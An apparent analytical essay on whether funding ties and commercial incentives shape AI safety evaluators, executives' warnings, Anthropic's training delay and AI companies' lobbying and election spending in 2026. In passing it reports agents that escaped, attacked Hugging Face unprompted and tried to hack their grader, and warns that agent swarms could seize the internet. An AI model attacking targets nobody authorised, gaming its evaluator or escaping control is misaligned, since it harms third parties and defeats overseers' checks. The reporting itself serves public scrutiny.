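SaferAI rates companies on how well they manage risk. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI scores twelve companies against 65 criteria and that Tallinn is its main funder. It also reports that an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board and comments on technical projects, including the rating method, and that SaferAI has published no conflict-of-interest policy. Because the newsletter has errors elsewhere, these ties need to be confirmed from SaferAI's own records before anyone relies on them.

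If the account is right, this is a closer conflict than any of METR's financial ties. An early investor in Anthropic would be the main source of income for an organisation that consistently ranks Anthropic above its competitors, and an Anthropic employee would have a say in how it ranks them.

SaferAI has also lowered Anthropic's rating. The newsletter refers to three downgrades, but the scores it gives show only two, from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to about 1.7 out of 5. An organisation set on flattering its funder's investment would not publish a score of 1.7, but a low score does not rule out favouritism. Customers, recruits and legislators often care more about which company is safest than about the score itself, so Anthropic could still advertise ranking first even if every company scored badly.

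Anthropic may deserve first place. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 AI Safety Index also gave it the best overall grade, a C+. But Tallinn, an Anthropic investor, co-founded the institute, so this ranking is not independent of the company's investors either. A ranking by an organisation with no connection to them would be stronger evidence.

### The case for the funders

When these donors began giving, hardly anyone else would pay for research on how advanced AI might go wrong. Berger defends this funding by arguing that philanthropy can act faster than government and that the public should not want the companies "regulating themselves". He also notes that the American and British governments' AI institutes have struggled to keep staff. Without Coefficient Giving's money, Redwood might not have been available for OpenAI to call when its agents escaped.

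This is a strong reason to be glad the money existed, but a weaker defence of the present arrangement, now that AI safety is well known and frontier companies are among the most valuable in the world. Governments could now pay for much more of the work, and METR's income from British and European public bodies shows that an evaluator can take public money and keep its private donors. However, public programmes are not always separate from private ones. The US National Science Foundation, for example, ran its $10.9 million AI safety programme in partnership with Open Philanthropy.

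Defenders can also point out that separate funders may offset one another's influence. The OpenAI Foundation gains when OpenAI does well, and Anthropic's founders and employees gain when Anthropic does, so organisations that depend on one might readily expose the other's failings. This works only where the funders' interests conflict. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt give through different organisations, but all three invested in Anthropic in 2021. All AI investors may also share an interest in avoiding rules that would slow the whole industry, and rivalry between companies would not correct for that.

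Simple self-interest is also an unlikely explanation for many donors' giving. Several were funding work on AI risk before Anthropic existed, and someone mainly trying to protect an investment in a company would have little reason to fund research into whether that company might cause a catastrophe. But sincere donors could still produce industrial selection. Those who believe that a careful company should be at the frontier may fund groups that want to make such companies safer and overlook groups that want them to stop.

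### What would show that money changes findings

Bak-Coleman's posts and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* trace ties between donors, companies and evaluators. Neither tests whether evaluators with those ties reach different conclusions from those without, and no published study of AI safety organisations appears to have done so. Bak-Coleman made a diagram of the network with extensive help from AI and asked readers to report mistakes. He also dismisses warnings that AI could destroy humanity as "crank claims", so he has a firm view of these organisations' work. An investigator could use the diagram to decide where to look, but its links do not show whether a given rating was fair.

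One test would have raters score each company twice on its published safety documents, once with its name shown and once with every identifying detail removed. Suppose raters whose funders own Anthropic shares put Anthropic 0.5 points ahead of its nearest rival with names shown but only 0.2 points ahead without them, while other raters put it 0.2 points ahead both times. (These figures are invented too.) The extra 0.3 points would suggest favouritism. If both groups gave the same scores throughout, critics would have to look for bias elsewhere, perhaps in the choice of criteria.

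A second test would use Coefficient Giving's published grants. A researcher could list the organisations that criticised Anthropic or called for binding limits on it, and check whether their funding later grew more slowly than that of comparable groups. Slower growth would not prove that they were penalised for their positions, because the funder might honestly think their work was worse. To separate the two explanations, the researcher would need the funder's internal assessments of applications, including rejected ones.

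Evaluators could also register each assessment in advance and report any that they abandon. Outsiders could then see whether critical work disappears before publication, which they cannot learn by comparing published reports. Small numbers will limit all of these methods. The AI Evaluator Forum has twelve members, and only a few organisations have had the access needed to assess a frontier company from the inside, so a modest bias could persist for years before anyone could detect it statistically.

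## Do executives' warnings serve their companies?

In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that AI was improving too fast for safety work to keep up, and the heads of rival companies agreed. His warning led METR's evaluators to start working inside Anthropic the following month. At the time of the warning, Anthropic was preparing to go public, and OpenAI had been considering it. Some critics saw the executives' warnings as a sales pitch, and others as an attempt to get rules that would hold competitors back. Defenders answered that the executives had held these views for years.

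### From a resignation to a record share sale

Anthropic had begun to change course before anyone resigned. Fortune (2026) reported that by 2 September the company had temporarily changed its pace of development. Some of its senior leaders and many of its employees had also signed a letter asking for more coordination on pace across the industry. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the evaluator Guidelight, told Fortune that this was a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions.

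On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then, for four months, at Anthropic, announced on X that he was resigning and leaving the industry. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". The post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon insisted that it was not a marketing stunt. He wrote that executives who sound measured in the press express more fear in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed. Newport's *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* quotes Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade.

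Coxon's complaint was narrower than many of the headlines. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure the researchers worked under, but he did not call it fake. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he expected any company under pressure to race would eventually cut corners.

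Four days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), in which he gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement. He was also alarmed by the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps: evaluators inside every frontier company, common limits agreed among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. Amodei added that pacing did not mean halting model training.

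Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably the same weekend. Olson counted four companies that endorsed a potential pause: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's rocket company SpaceX, which now also develops AI. Global markets dipped on the Monday, which Olson attributed to investors wondering how a slowdown would affect economies that AI had helped to grow. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a hoax designed to help China.

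The two expected share listings then diverged. According to Garfinkle's *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (2026), Altman had told Fortune on 11 September that OpenAI would not list in 2026 because the moment was ill-advised "given everything happening with safety". The company now expects to list in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

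Anthropic raised $81.3 billion on 19 November, at $83 a share, in the largest initial public offering in history, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In mid-September, Olson had reported expectations that it would seek $100 billion at a valuation of $2 trillion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares opened at $111.50 and closed at just over $97, 17 per cent above the offer price, on a day when US share indexes hit seven-month lows. At that closing price, the roughly 240 million shares each co-founder held in October were worth about $23 billion.

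In a second essay, published eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also proposed legislation, including mandatory testing and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Lotz (2026) noted in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei still considered a complete halt "infeasible and undesirable".

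### Danger as advertising

An executive who warns that a product is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. The reasoning is that AI capable of killing everyone must also be capable of running a customer's accounts department.

The better-supported version is that companies advertise their caution. In *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to be seeking public favour. According to the report, the companies saw Coxon's post as a chance to present themselves as careful market leaders just when they needed fresh capital. Quartz had already written that an earlier essay by Amodei on the risks of AI "also reads as a positioning statement". Anthropic's spokesperson, however, told the Associated Press that the company had been calling for regulation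 for several years, and OpenAI's pointed out that OpenAI had recently paused the training of its most advanced models.

Amodei himself provides some of the best evidence that caution benefits a company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he explained that many recruits join Anthropic because they know it for some responsible practice. He asks them to give this reason to the companies they turned down, which then become much more interested in the practice. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and believes that it makes the whole industry safer. It may well, but a practice that attracts scarce engineers is also worth money to the company that adopts it first. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) suspects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the effect is partly an illusion, because people who want a job at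 Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever they think Anthropic values.

If advertising were the main motive, the warnings should be loudest before a sale of shares. Amodei's September essay fits, since it came two months before Anthropic's offering. But METR had published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack in late August, and Coxon had resigned that week, so an executive with nothing to sell might have chosen the same moment. The November essay fits less well because Anthropic already had the investors' money. Its staff still had reason to care about the share price, though. *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026) reports that they could sell only 10 per cent of their shares on the first day. Google and SpaceX had no offering to promote, since shares in Google's parent company have traded for decades and SpaceX had listed in June.

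One would also expect a salesman to dwell on what the product can do and pass over its faults. Amodei's main example was of agents belonging to Anthropic's chief competitor, which attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Businesses want software that follows instructions, so this would be a strange way to sell AI agents in general, but a company known for caution can benefit from a rival's accident. That is possible even though Amodei mentioned that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

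The market's reaction is weak evidence either way. Investors clearly did not treat that weekend's warnings as good news, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed shares that could fall, and people selling other shares may have feared the slowdown more than the danger. Anthropic's record offering does not show that warnings attract investors, either. It raised almost $19 billion less than the press had expected in September, and nobody knows what it would have raised if Amodei had not given warnings.

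### Rules that freeze a lead

Olson reported that David Sacks and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley have both argued several times that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could freeze their lead. If a company is three months ahead of its nearest rival and everyone pauses development for six months, it will still be three months ahead and will have spent half a year selling the best product on the market. The fixed costs of complying with safety rules can add to the advantage, since they weigh most on small companies.

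Some of Amodei's words support this argument. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give frontier companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He presumably meant to reassure, but a company outside the leading group might read it differently. He also wrote that slowing down had made little sense in 2023. OpenAI was ahead of Anthropic then. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that by September 2026, Anthropic was winning the race and had told investors of a potential market of $30 trillion.

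Amodei explains his change of mind by saying that the models of 2023 were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compares the attempt to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is plausible, but the models became capable over the same years in which Anthropic took the lead, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which development changed his mind.

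Gavin Baker, a technology investor, said that Amodei was surely sincere but objected that the proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". Baker also said that he did not want a few people to control intelligence.

The advocates of this explanation have interests too:

- Sacks, who has AI investments while co-chairing the president's technology council, has blamed the calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".
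- Gurley made his career at the venture capital firm Benchmark. Venture capitalists earn their largest returns when young companies overtake established ones, so rules that protect the leaders would cost them money.
- Baker runs the investment firm Atreides Management. In the week of his comments, Garfinkle listed Atreides among the backers of an $875 million funding round for Positron AI, which develops hardware for running AI models. A slowdown could reduce demand for such hardware.

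Sacks's position is the most serious of the three because what he says about a slowdown may affect what the government does. Olson noted that two other business leaders, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Satya Nadella of Microsoft, favour open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and that controls on AI might restrict the Chinese open-weight models that many American businesses use to save money. Nvidia and Microsoft would have commercial reasons to resist a slowdown even if it were the right policy.

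If the leading companies wanted to freeze the race, we would expect the companies trailing them to object. Instead, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX endorsed the idea. Perhaps they would rather trail in a closed group than compete with newcomers. But if we count both support and opposition from rivals as evidence that the leaders want a freeze for their own benefit, we can't use rivals' behaviour to test that claim.

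A company seeking protection should also want a federal law that overrides stricter state laws and shields companies that comply with it from lawsuits. But in his second essay, Amodei wrote that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that following the rules should not protect a company from liability when it fails to take reasonable care. Mowshowitz, who criticises much of the essay, strongly agreed with him on both points. Still, what a company's lobbyists ask for is better evidence of what it wants than an essay, which is not binding.

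People who suspect the leading companies of self-interest also disagree about what governments should do. Sacks opposes new regulation. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely. He wants governments to regulate the companies more firmly, but objects to letting Amodei decide how.

### Scott Alexander's reply

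In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) called the theories about advertising and regulatory capture "clearly false", along with the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. He argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that the executives were worried before they had companies, and that the supposed plots would be incredibly dumb.

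For the outside experts, he relied on a 2024 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and 72 per cent wanted more priority for safety research. These results count against the view that companies invented the fear, because most of the researchers were academics with no company affiliation and no shares to promote.

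The survey does not quite establish Alexander's claim that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders, because he gave no separate figure for insiders. The answers also depend on the question's wording, which in the previous year's round shifted the share of respondents who gave such an outcome at least a 10 per cent chance between 38 and 51 per cent. Academics who do not work for a company may still have company funding, as Abdalla and Abdalla found many AI professors did.

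Alexander's individual examples are strong, but one needs a correction. He wrote that neither Geoffrey Hinton nor Yoshua Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company, though he also mentioned that Hinton worked for Google until 2023. Their warnings still deserve considerable weight, since Hinton left Google to speak freely. The two shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun. Alexander pointedly noted that LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and isn't worried. LeCun and Amodei both have a stake in AI companies, which is a reason to seek a second opinion on LeCun's reassurances as well as Amodei's warnings.

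The evidence about Amodei's past is stronger still. Alexander cited the 62-page record of a conversation on 27 October 2013 about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligence. Amodei, then a biophysicist at Stanford with no job in the technology industry, took part alongside Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's best-known researcher, and Holden Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, among others. Three years later Amodei co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early research agenda for the field. In a 2017 podcast he worried that companies would neglect safety in an arms race and hoped to get them to cooperate. Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired at OpenAI that year, proposed a coalition of AI laboratories. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help to raise money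 and win. Hedley later campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring and is not a neutral witness, but Amodei's remarks on the podcast are on record.

Amodei therefore did not make up his fears to sell shares. But Alexander goes too far in claiming that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies. A debate over one institute's strategy shows that Amodei took the danger seriously in 2013, but not that he already held his present views. His call for a slowdown is certainly new, because he says that in 2023 he thought the idea made little sense. Sacks and Gurley object to the slowdown, so showing that Amodei has long been afraid does not answer their objection. A person can also hold a belief honestly for years before it becomes profitable, and then have less reason to question it.

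The objection that the warnings would be a dumb corporate plot has some merit. They upset investors, annoyed a president who could help or hurt the industry, and gave arguments to people who want to ban advanced AI. But companies do adopt bad strategies, and the Associated Press's sources thought there were real political gains to be made before the midterm elections.

Alexander has his own interest, mainly in his reputation, because he has argued for years that AI is dangerous. In 2025 he helped write *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of AI escaping human control, with members of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development. His reply is a good argument against the theory of a deliberate conspiracy, but a much weaker one against Baker, who accepted that Amodei was sincere and still objected.

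### How much a warning tells a listener

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief given new evidence, can make the disagreement more exact. A listener multiplies the initial odds that a claim is true by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 per cent chance (odds of 1 to 4) that the newest AI models are seriously dangerous. An expert with no stake would have an 80 per cent chance of warning her if the danger were real and a 10 per cent chance if it were not. The expert's warning is therefore 8 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises her odds to 2 to 1, or 67 per cent. An executive who profits from alarm would have a 90 per cent chance of warning her if the danger were real, but also a 60 per cent chance if it were not. The executive's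 warning is only 1.5 times as likely if the danger is real, so it raises her estimate to just 27 per cent. The table adds three other cases, and all its numbers are invented.

| What the legislator sees | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Ratio | Her belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An expert with no stake warns | 80% | 10% | 8 | 67% |
| An executive who gains from alarm warns | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 27% |
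| An executive who would warn in any case does so | 90% | 90% | 1 | 20% |
| An executive warns and accepts a small loss | 60% | 30% | 2 | 33% |
| An executive warns and makes a large sacrifice | 40% | 5% | 8 | 67% |

Even a warning from an executive who would give it whether or not the danger was real doesn't lower her belief, which stays at 20 per cent. People who take a self-interested warning as a sign that the danger is imaginary are mistaken, because a warning that provides no evidence for a danger isn't evidence against it. Her belief should fall only if executives were more likely to give warnings when there was no danger than when there was.

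Few executives would give up a large sum even if the danger were real, but far fewer would do so to support a story they did not believe. Economists call such a sacrifice a costly signal, and it can be informative even though it is rare. It mainly shows that the speaker is sincere. Sincere experts can still be wrong, so in the example, the executive's sacrifice gets no more weight than the opinion of an expert with no stake.

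The legislator can also learn from silence. The executive who profits from alarm has a 10 per cent chance of staying quiet if the danger is real and a 40 per cent chance if it isn't, so silence would reduce the legislator's belief in the danger to about 6 per cent. An investor who profits from rapid development has the opposite incentive, so reassurance from that investor should hardly move her, while a warning should worry her a great deal.

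Much of the dispute between Alexander and the critics is about the false-alarm rate, which is 60 per cent in the second row. Alexander believes that warnings hurt the companies, so he would expect few false alarms. If the rate were 15 per cent, the same warning would raise the legislator's belief to 60 per cent. The critics believe that warnings help the companies, and would put the rate higher.

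The number of independent warnings she has heard also matters. Independent warnings from four executives, each with a ratio of 1.5, would raise her belief to 56 per cent. But the four companies that spoke up in September had similar incentives and were reacting to the same incident, the same resignation and one another, so she should count their warnings as little more than one.

### The six-week training delay

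Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Employees must stay for six months before they own any of their shares, so he gave up equity that Alexander thinks was probably worth millions. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," Coxon told Axios. He still owns shares in OpenAI, and he gained an enormous audience overnight, which is another kind of interest. But few people would give up that much money for attention, so his resignation is good evidence that he meant what he said.

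Altman's postponement of OpenAI's listing is much weaker evidence. In June, before the Hugging Face attack, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn* that the company was considering a delay to 2027 because Altman was holding out for a higher valuation. EconoTimes later reported that OpenAI had cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to at most $20 billion because investors were less interested than it had hoped. Altman may also have been worried about safety, but the public can infer little about his fears from a delay that might have had commercial reasons.

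Anthropic's training delay falls between the two. The company moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, from November to January. Amodei said it wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the files that contain a trained model, from theft. No incident had prompted the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a paragraph in which Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead and lost six weeks of it, it would have given up nearly half. That is hard to reconcile with a plan to freeze the lead, which would require everyone to stop together.

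The AI Futures Project thinks the six-week delay will make far less difference to the technology. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reported that in the group's model the delay postponed dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he suspected this was slightly too low. Anthropic is continuing its other research, so its staff can spend the six weeks improving the methods for the later training run.

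Lifland was more impressed by a less prominent promise. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making models more capable. The group estimated that if Anthropic kept this up throughout the period in which AI rapidly improves itself, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four weeks. Amodei suggested a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days, which the group expects would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months.

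These estimates are very uncertain, as Lifland himself says of some of them, and the group has a position to defend. It wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, so it was unlikely to consider six weeks enough. Its executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, risked $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a promise not to criticise OpenAI, which is some evidence that he is sincere but not that the group's model is right.

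The estimate of two to three days also measures the delay's effect on danger, not its cost to Anthropic. A delay could lose a company customers without making the public safer, or protect the public at almost no cost to the company. The cost is what matters for judging Amodei's sincerity. Still, if the delay barely slows Anthropic's progress, it probably costs the company less than "very substantial" suggests.

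Readers on LessWrong disagreed about how much Anthropic had sacrificed by its six-week delay. One asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and was moving on to the later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic had made other sacrifices, including moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to alignment and safety. The same reader thought that OpenAI had lost about as much time to its own safety problems that autumn. If so, Anthropic could wait six weeks without falling behind its main competitor, and the delay would be a smaller sacrifice than it looks.

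Amodei also announced the delay after the share offering. If he had announced it beforehand, when the news might have lowered the price investors paid, the public would have learned more about how much he was willing to lose.

On this evidence, the delay looks closer to the small loss in the table than to the large sacrifice. It should make a listener somewhat more confident in Amodei, but much less so than Coxon's resignation should make them in Coxon. Better information could change that judgement. METR's staff inside Anthropic, whatever their own ties to the company, might be able to find out what it did with the chips it had reserved for the training run. If the chips went straight to other capabilities work, Anthropic lost little by the delay.

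Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that the company sometimes does the right thing even when this hurts it in the short run, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes events leave it no choice. Because a company naturally publicises the sacrifices it makes, judging it fairly would also require a list of those it considered and refused.

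### Why sincerity does not settle the matter

Even if Amodei believes every word of both essays, he still has a conflict of interest. At the first day's closing price, a 1 per cent rise in Anthropic's shares would add about $230 million to the value of the stake a co-founder held in October, and the rules Amodei proposes could easily move the price by more than 1 per cent. The unnoticed bias that worried Thompson could affect small choices that few outsiders would think to question, such as whether a waiting period should last 60 or 90 days, or how capable a model must be before the rules apply to it.

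Even if Sacks proved that every one of those rules would make Anthropic richer, AI might still be as dangerous as Amodei says. Amodei's wealth has no bearing on whether a swarm of agents could take over the internet. METR's analysis of the Hugging Face attack can help answer that question.

Legislators can therefore take the warning seriously without adopting the accompanying remedy. Lifland took roughly this approach to the second essay. He supported mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and resident evaluators, but asked for a longer waiting period and rejected Amodei's view that a pause would be undesirable.

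## Lobbying and campaign money beside public statements

Executives usually discuss regulation in general terms, but their lobbyists have to take positions on particular clauses. Comparing the two helps outsiders check what a company wants, though a mismatch doesn't necessarily mean anyone was insincere. A company may change its mind between a speech and a lobbying letter, or support a bill's aim but think it is poorly drafted. The comparison is most useful when both statements concern the same rule and were made at about the same time.

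### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

In May 2023, Sam Altman asked the US Senate for a licensing agency. Soon after, he said in London that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but within days he said it had no plans to leave. In June, Time magazine published documents from the European Commission about OpenAI's earlier lobbying. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, the company had argued that its language model GPT-3 was not in itself "high-risk", a category with demanding legal duties, although customers might use it in high-risk ways.

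OpenAI told Time that European policymakers had asked for its views and that the draft law had since changed substantially. The timing also helps its case, since it wrote the paper before ChatGPT existed and eight months before Altman testified. Its request was also reasonable, because the same model can write birthday cards and screen job applicants, and a law can regulate the screening without treating the model as dangerous. But Altman told the senators that the most capable models needed a licence because of what they could do, regardless of how customers used them. Either he had changed his mind or OpenAI wanted different rules in Europe and the United States.

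The final Act, adopted in 2024, does not class general-purpose models as high-risk by default, which is what OpenAI wanted. It does impose separate duties on their developers, including testing and incident reporting for the most capable models. Nobody can say how much OpenAI's paper contributed, since Microsoft and Google had lobbied in a similar direction. *Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) notes that Google also asked the EU to leave open-source software out of the Act. The Act now contains such an exemption, but it does not cover high-risk uses.

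### California's safety bills

Under California's 2024 bill SB 1047, developers of models costing more than $100 million to train would have had to take precautions against catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed it, arguing that such risks were a federal matter and that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. This was consistent with Altman's request for a federal agency, but Congress was nowhere near creating one, and a company gives up little by supporting regulation only where it is unlikely to pass. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of the industry, wrote that large parts of it fought even this narrow bill "with all their might".

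Anthropic, which was already warning about catastrophic risks, first asked for amendments that would weaken the state's power to act before harm occurred. After legislators made many of the changes, it told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

Dario Amodei defended this record in a post on X on 7 December 2026. A full Chinese translation appears in 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He wrote that the original bill could not have become law unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that all of them loathed it. He spent hours a day for several weeks on the text, drafted alternatives, and tried to persuade other companies to soften their opposition. He also said that an investor had threatened Anthropic to make it oppose the bill outright.

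The veto supports part of Amodei's account, because if the weaker bill failed, the stronger one would probably have failed too. But it also shows that the compromise did not work, and critics could argue that Anthropic gave up protections for nothing, since the other large companies stayed opposed. Amodei's description of his private efforts is hard to check, because only he and the people he spoke to know what he asked for.

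In 2025 California passed a milder law, SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as compliant if they had already accepted comparable federal or European commitments. By then Altman, who had proposed licences two years earlier, had told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. OpenAI's lobbying was therefore consistent with his new public position.

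Amodei wrote that Anthropic had supplied a stronger draft of SB 53, which the bill's authors weakened to get another large company to at least stay neutral. He also wrote that the law made it possible to push for stronger bills in five other states, and claimed a key role in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois.

### The argument that the science is too young

Yew and Judge describe a subtler way of resisting regulation, in which companies use safety work to influence what the law requires. Their main example is the testing of AI models for dangerous abilities. Companies present these tests as rigorous enough to support voluntary promises, such as adding safeguards once a model reaches a certain capability level. But when governments propose binding rules, the same companies describe the science of testing as "nascent", as OpenAI did in a 2023 submission to the US government.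 In Anthropic's 2024 response to SB 1047, Amodei called the immaturity of the science "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

Both claims can be true, since a test may be good enough to guide voluntary precautions but too crude for a law to rely on. Yew and Judge accept that the techniques may protect people, but they object that the cycle could continue indefinitely. Companies fund academics and work with government institutes to improve the tests, the research gives voluntary promises more authority, and there is always more research to do before anyone legislates.

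Yew and Judge infer this purpose from the effects and do not have internal documents in which a company admits to it. It would be fairer to test whether a company drops the argument as the science improves. Anthropic partly dropped it in June 2026, when it proposed mandatory testing and audits, with power for the government to stop dangerous releases. Amodei says nobody pressed the company to do so. But the company's own legislative text was less strict, so the proposal is not strong evidence against Yew and Judge's interpretation.

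### Anthropic's draft federal bill

Politico published that text on 16 October 2026, after Anthropic had circulated it confidentially in Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

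Under Anthropic's leaked draft of an AI safety bill, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend one (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The draft would also override state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of SB 53. AI companies could pay their own evaluators as long as the fee did not depend on the result. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

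Safety advocates compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that Anthropic's version read like business interests prevailing over safety and might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was. He also objected that evaluators could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding checks at the lowest price. This is a serious flaw in a system meant to produce independent evidence, because a company could choose a lenient evaluator without paying for a particular result.

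Anthropic has given two different explanations of the draft bill. In October a spokesperson said that it represented the company's published framework and contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The company also told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that section. In December Amodei wrote that the text was not meant to be a complete bill or even the start of a negotiation. He said that some congressional offices had asked for the framework in legislative language, and that his staff had made it look too finished and the section on state laws too broad. He took responsibility but had not read the text himself, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*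 also reports.

His explanation is plausible, since a chief executive would probably read a bill he was determined to pass. But legislators' staff often borrow language from drafts that companies send them, so an unfinished text can still end up in law. The mistake he admits is also awkward because it would have spared Anthropic from following different rules in different states.

Amodei still defended the role of the courts. He argued that an agency free to block models might become careless and approve too much, while one that had to justify its decisions to a judge would be more thorough. He added that Anthropic's experience of releasing models helps it foresee such effects. His interest in the outcome does not refute his argument about how agencies behave. However, legislators could encourage the same thoroughness by requiring the agency to give reasons and allowing the company to appeal,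 without making the government win a case before it could stop a release.

The draft did not plainly contradict Anthropic's public position on state laws. *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (Sunil, 2026) reported that in June the company had asked Congress not to block these laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks. That position allowed a good enough federal law to override the states, but the critics complained that the draft was not good enough. Amodei's second essay on pacing was firmer, leaving states free to go further in most areas.

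That essay appeared on 30 November, when Democrats were preparing to take control of both houses of Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Amodei says Anthropic seeks the strongest law that is politically possible, which would explain a tougher position after the election. But a company that simply adjusted to whoever held power would also have taken a tougher position. The amendments Anthropic requests in 2027 should help show which explanation is right, particularly if it has a chance to weaken a bill that would pass without its help.

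### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies, their founders and their employees also spent heavily on the midterm elections. The largest network, Leading the Future, includes the super PAC that Andreessen Horowitz helped launch. *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* (Fearn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, each gave the network $12.5 million. Their gifts made up a third of what its main super PAC had received by the end of June, and half of what the couple had promised. The network says it supports federal rules but opposes policies that would stifle innovation.

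Anthropic has funded opposition to Leading the Future. In February 2026 the company announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, a nonprofit allied with super PACs that support candidates who favour AI safeguards. In his December post, Amodei describes funding such opposition as part of the company's defence of state regulation.

| Group | Backers include | Money |
|---|---|---|
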